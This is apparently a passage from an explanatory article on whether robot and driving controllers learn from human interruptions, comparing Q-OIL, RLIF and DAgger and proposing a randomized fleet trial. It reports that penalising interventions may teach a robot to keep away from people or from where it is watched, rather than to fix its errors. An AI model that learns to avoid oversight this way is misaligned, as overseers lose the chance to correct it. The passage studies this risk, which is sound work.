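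Orseau and Armstrong assume that the reward is already correct and that the controller has nothing to learn from an interruption. That may be true when the interruption is due to rain, but a driver who brakes for a pedestrian gives the policy information it lacks. Teegavarapu and colleagues compared Q-OIL with RLIF, an earlier method that penalises a robot for the situations leading up to an intervention. This penalty reduces the number of interventions whether or not people step in because of real errors. If they do, the robot learns to avoid the errors. If they step in for convenience, or only where they can see the robot, it may learn to keep away from people instead.

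Retraining between versions gives engineers a chance to notice such a habit before release. Copying corrections, as DAgger does, avoids this particular incentive because the policy is not trained to maximise a reward that an interruption could reduce.

### The missing comparison

None of these studies followed deployed machines to find out whether corrections reduced later errors. Human-gated DAgger had a very small test on a real car, Q-OIL ran on real robots in a laboratory, and Ren and colleagues tested their retrained policies only in simulation. They report that an earlier system, World Engine, improved in road tests after training on fleet records. But World Engine used those records to generate new traffic situations and did not learn directly from the drivers' corrections.

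Software updates after known errors also do not establish what a controller learns from being corrected. Waymo's June recall failed to keep its cars out of closed freeway lanes, but the company has not said whether the recall involved retraining, so the failure may not be evidence either way.

A manufacturer of supervised cars could run the missing test by training two versions of its controller that differed only in whether the data included takeovers, and assigning them to cars at random. If drivers correct a certain error once every 1,000 km, the study would need about 350,000 km of driving with each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a one-fifth reduction in that rate. At 50 km a day, 1,000 cars per version could cover that distance in a week. Detecting a similar reduction in the rare errors that cause serious crashes would take far longer.

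The study would have to count the errors directly, for instance by reviewing a random sample of video from both groups. Counting takeovers would be a poor substitute, because drivers also take over less often when they watch the road less.
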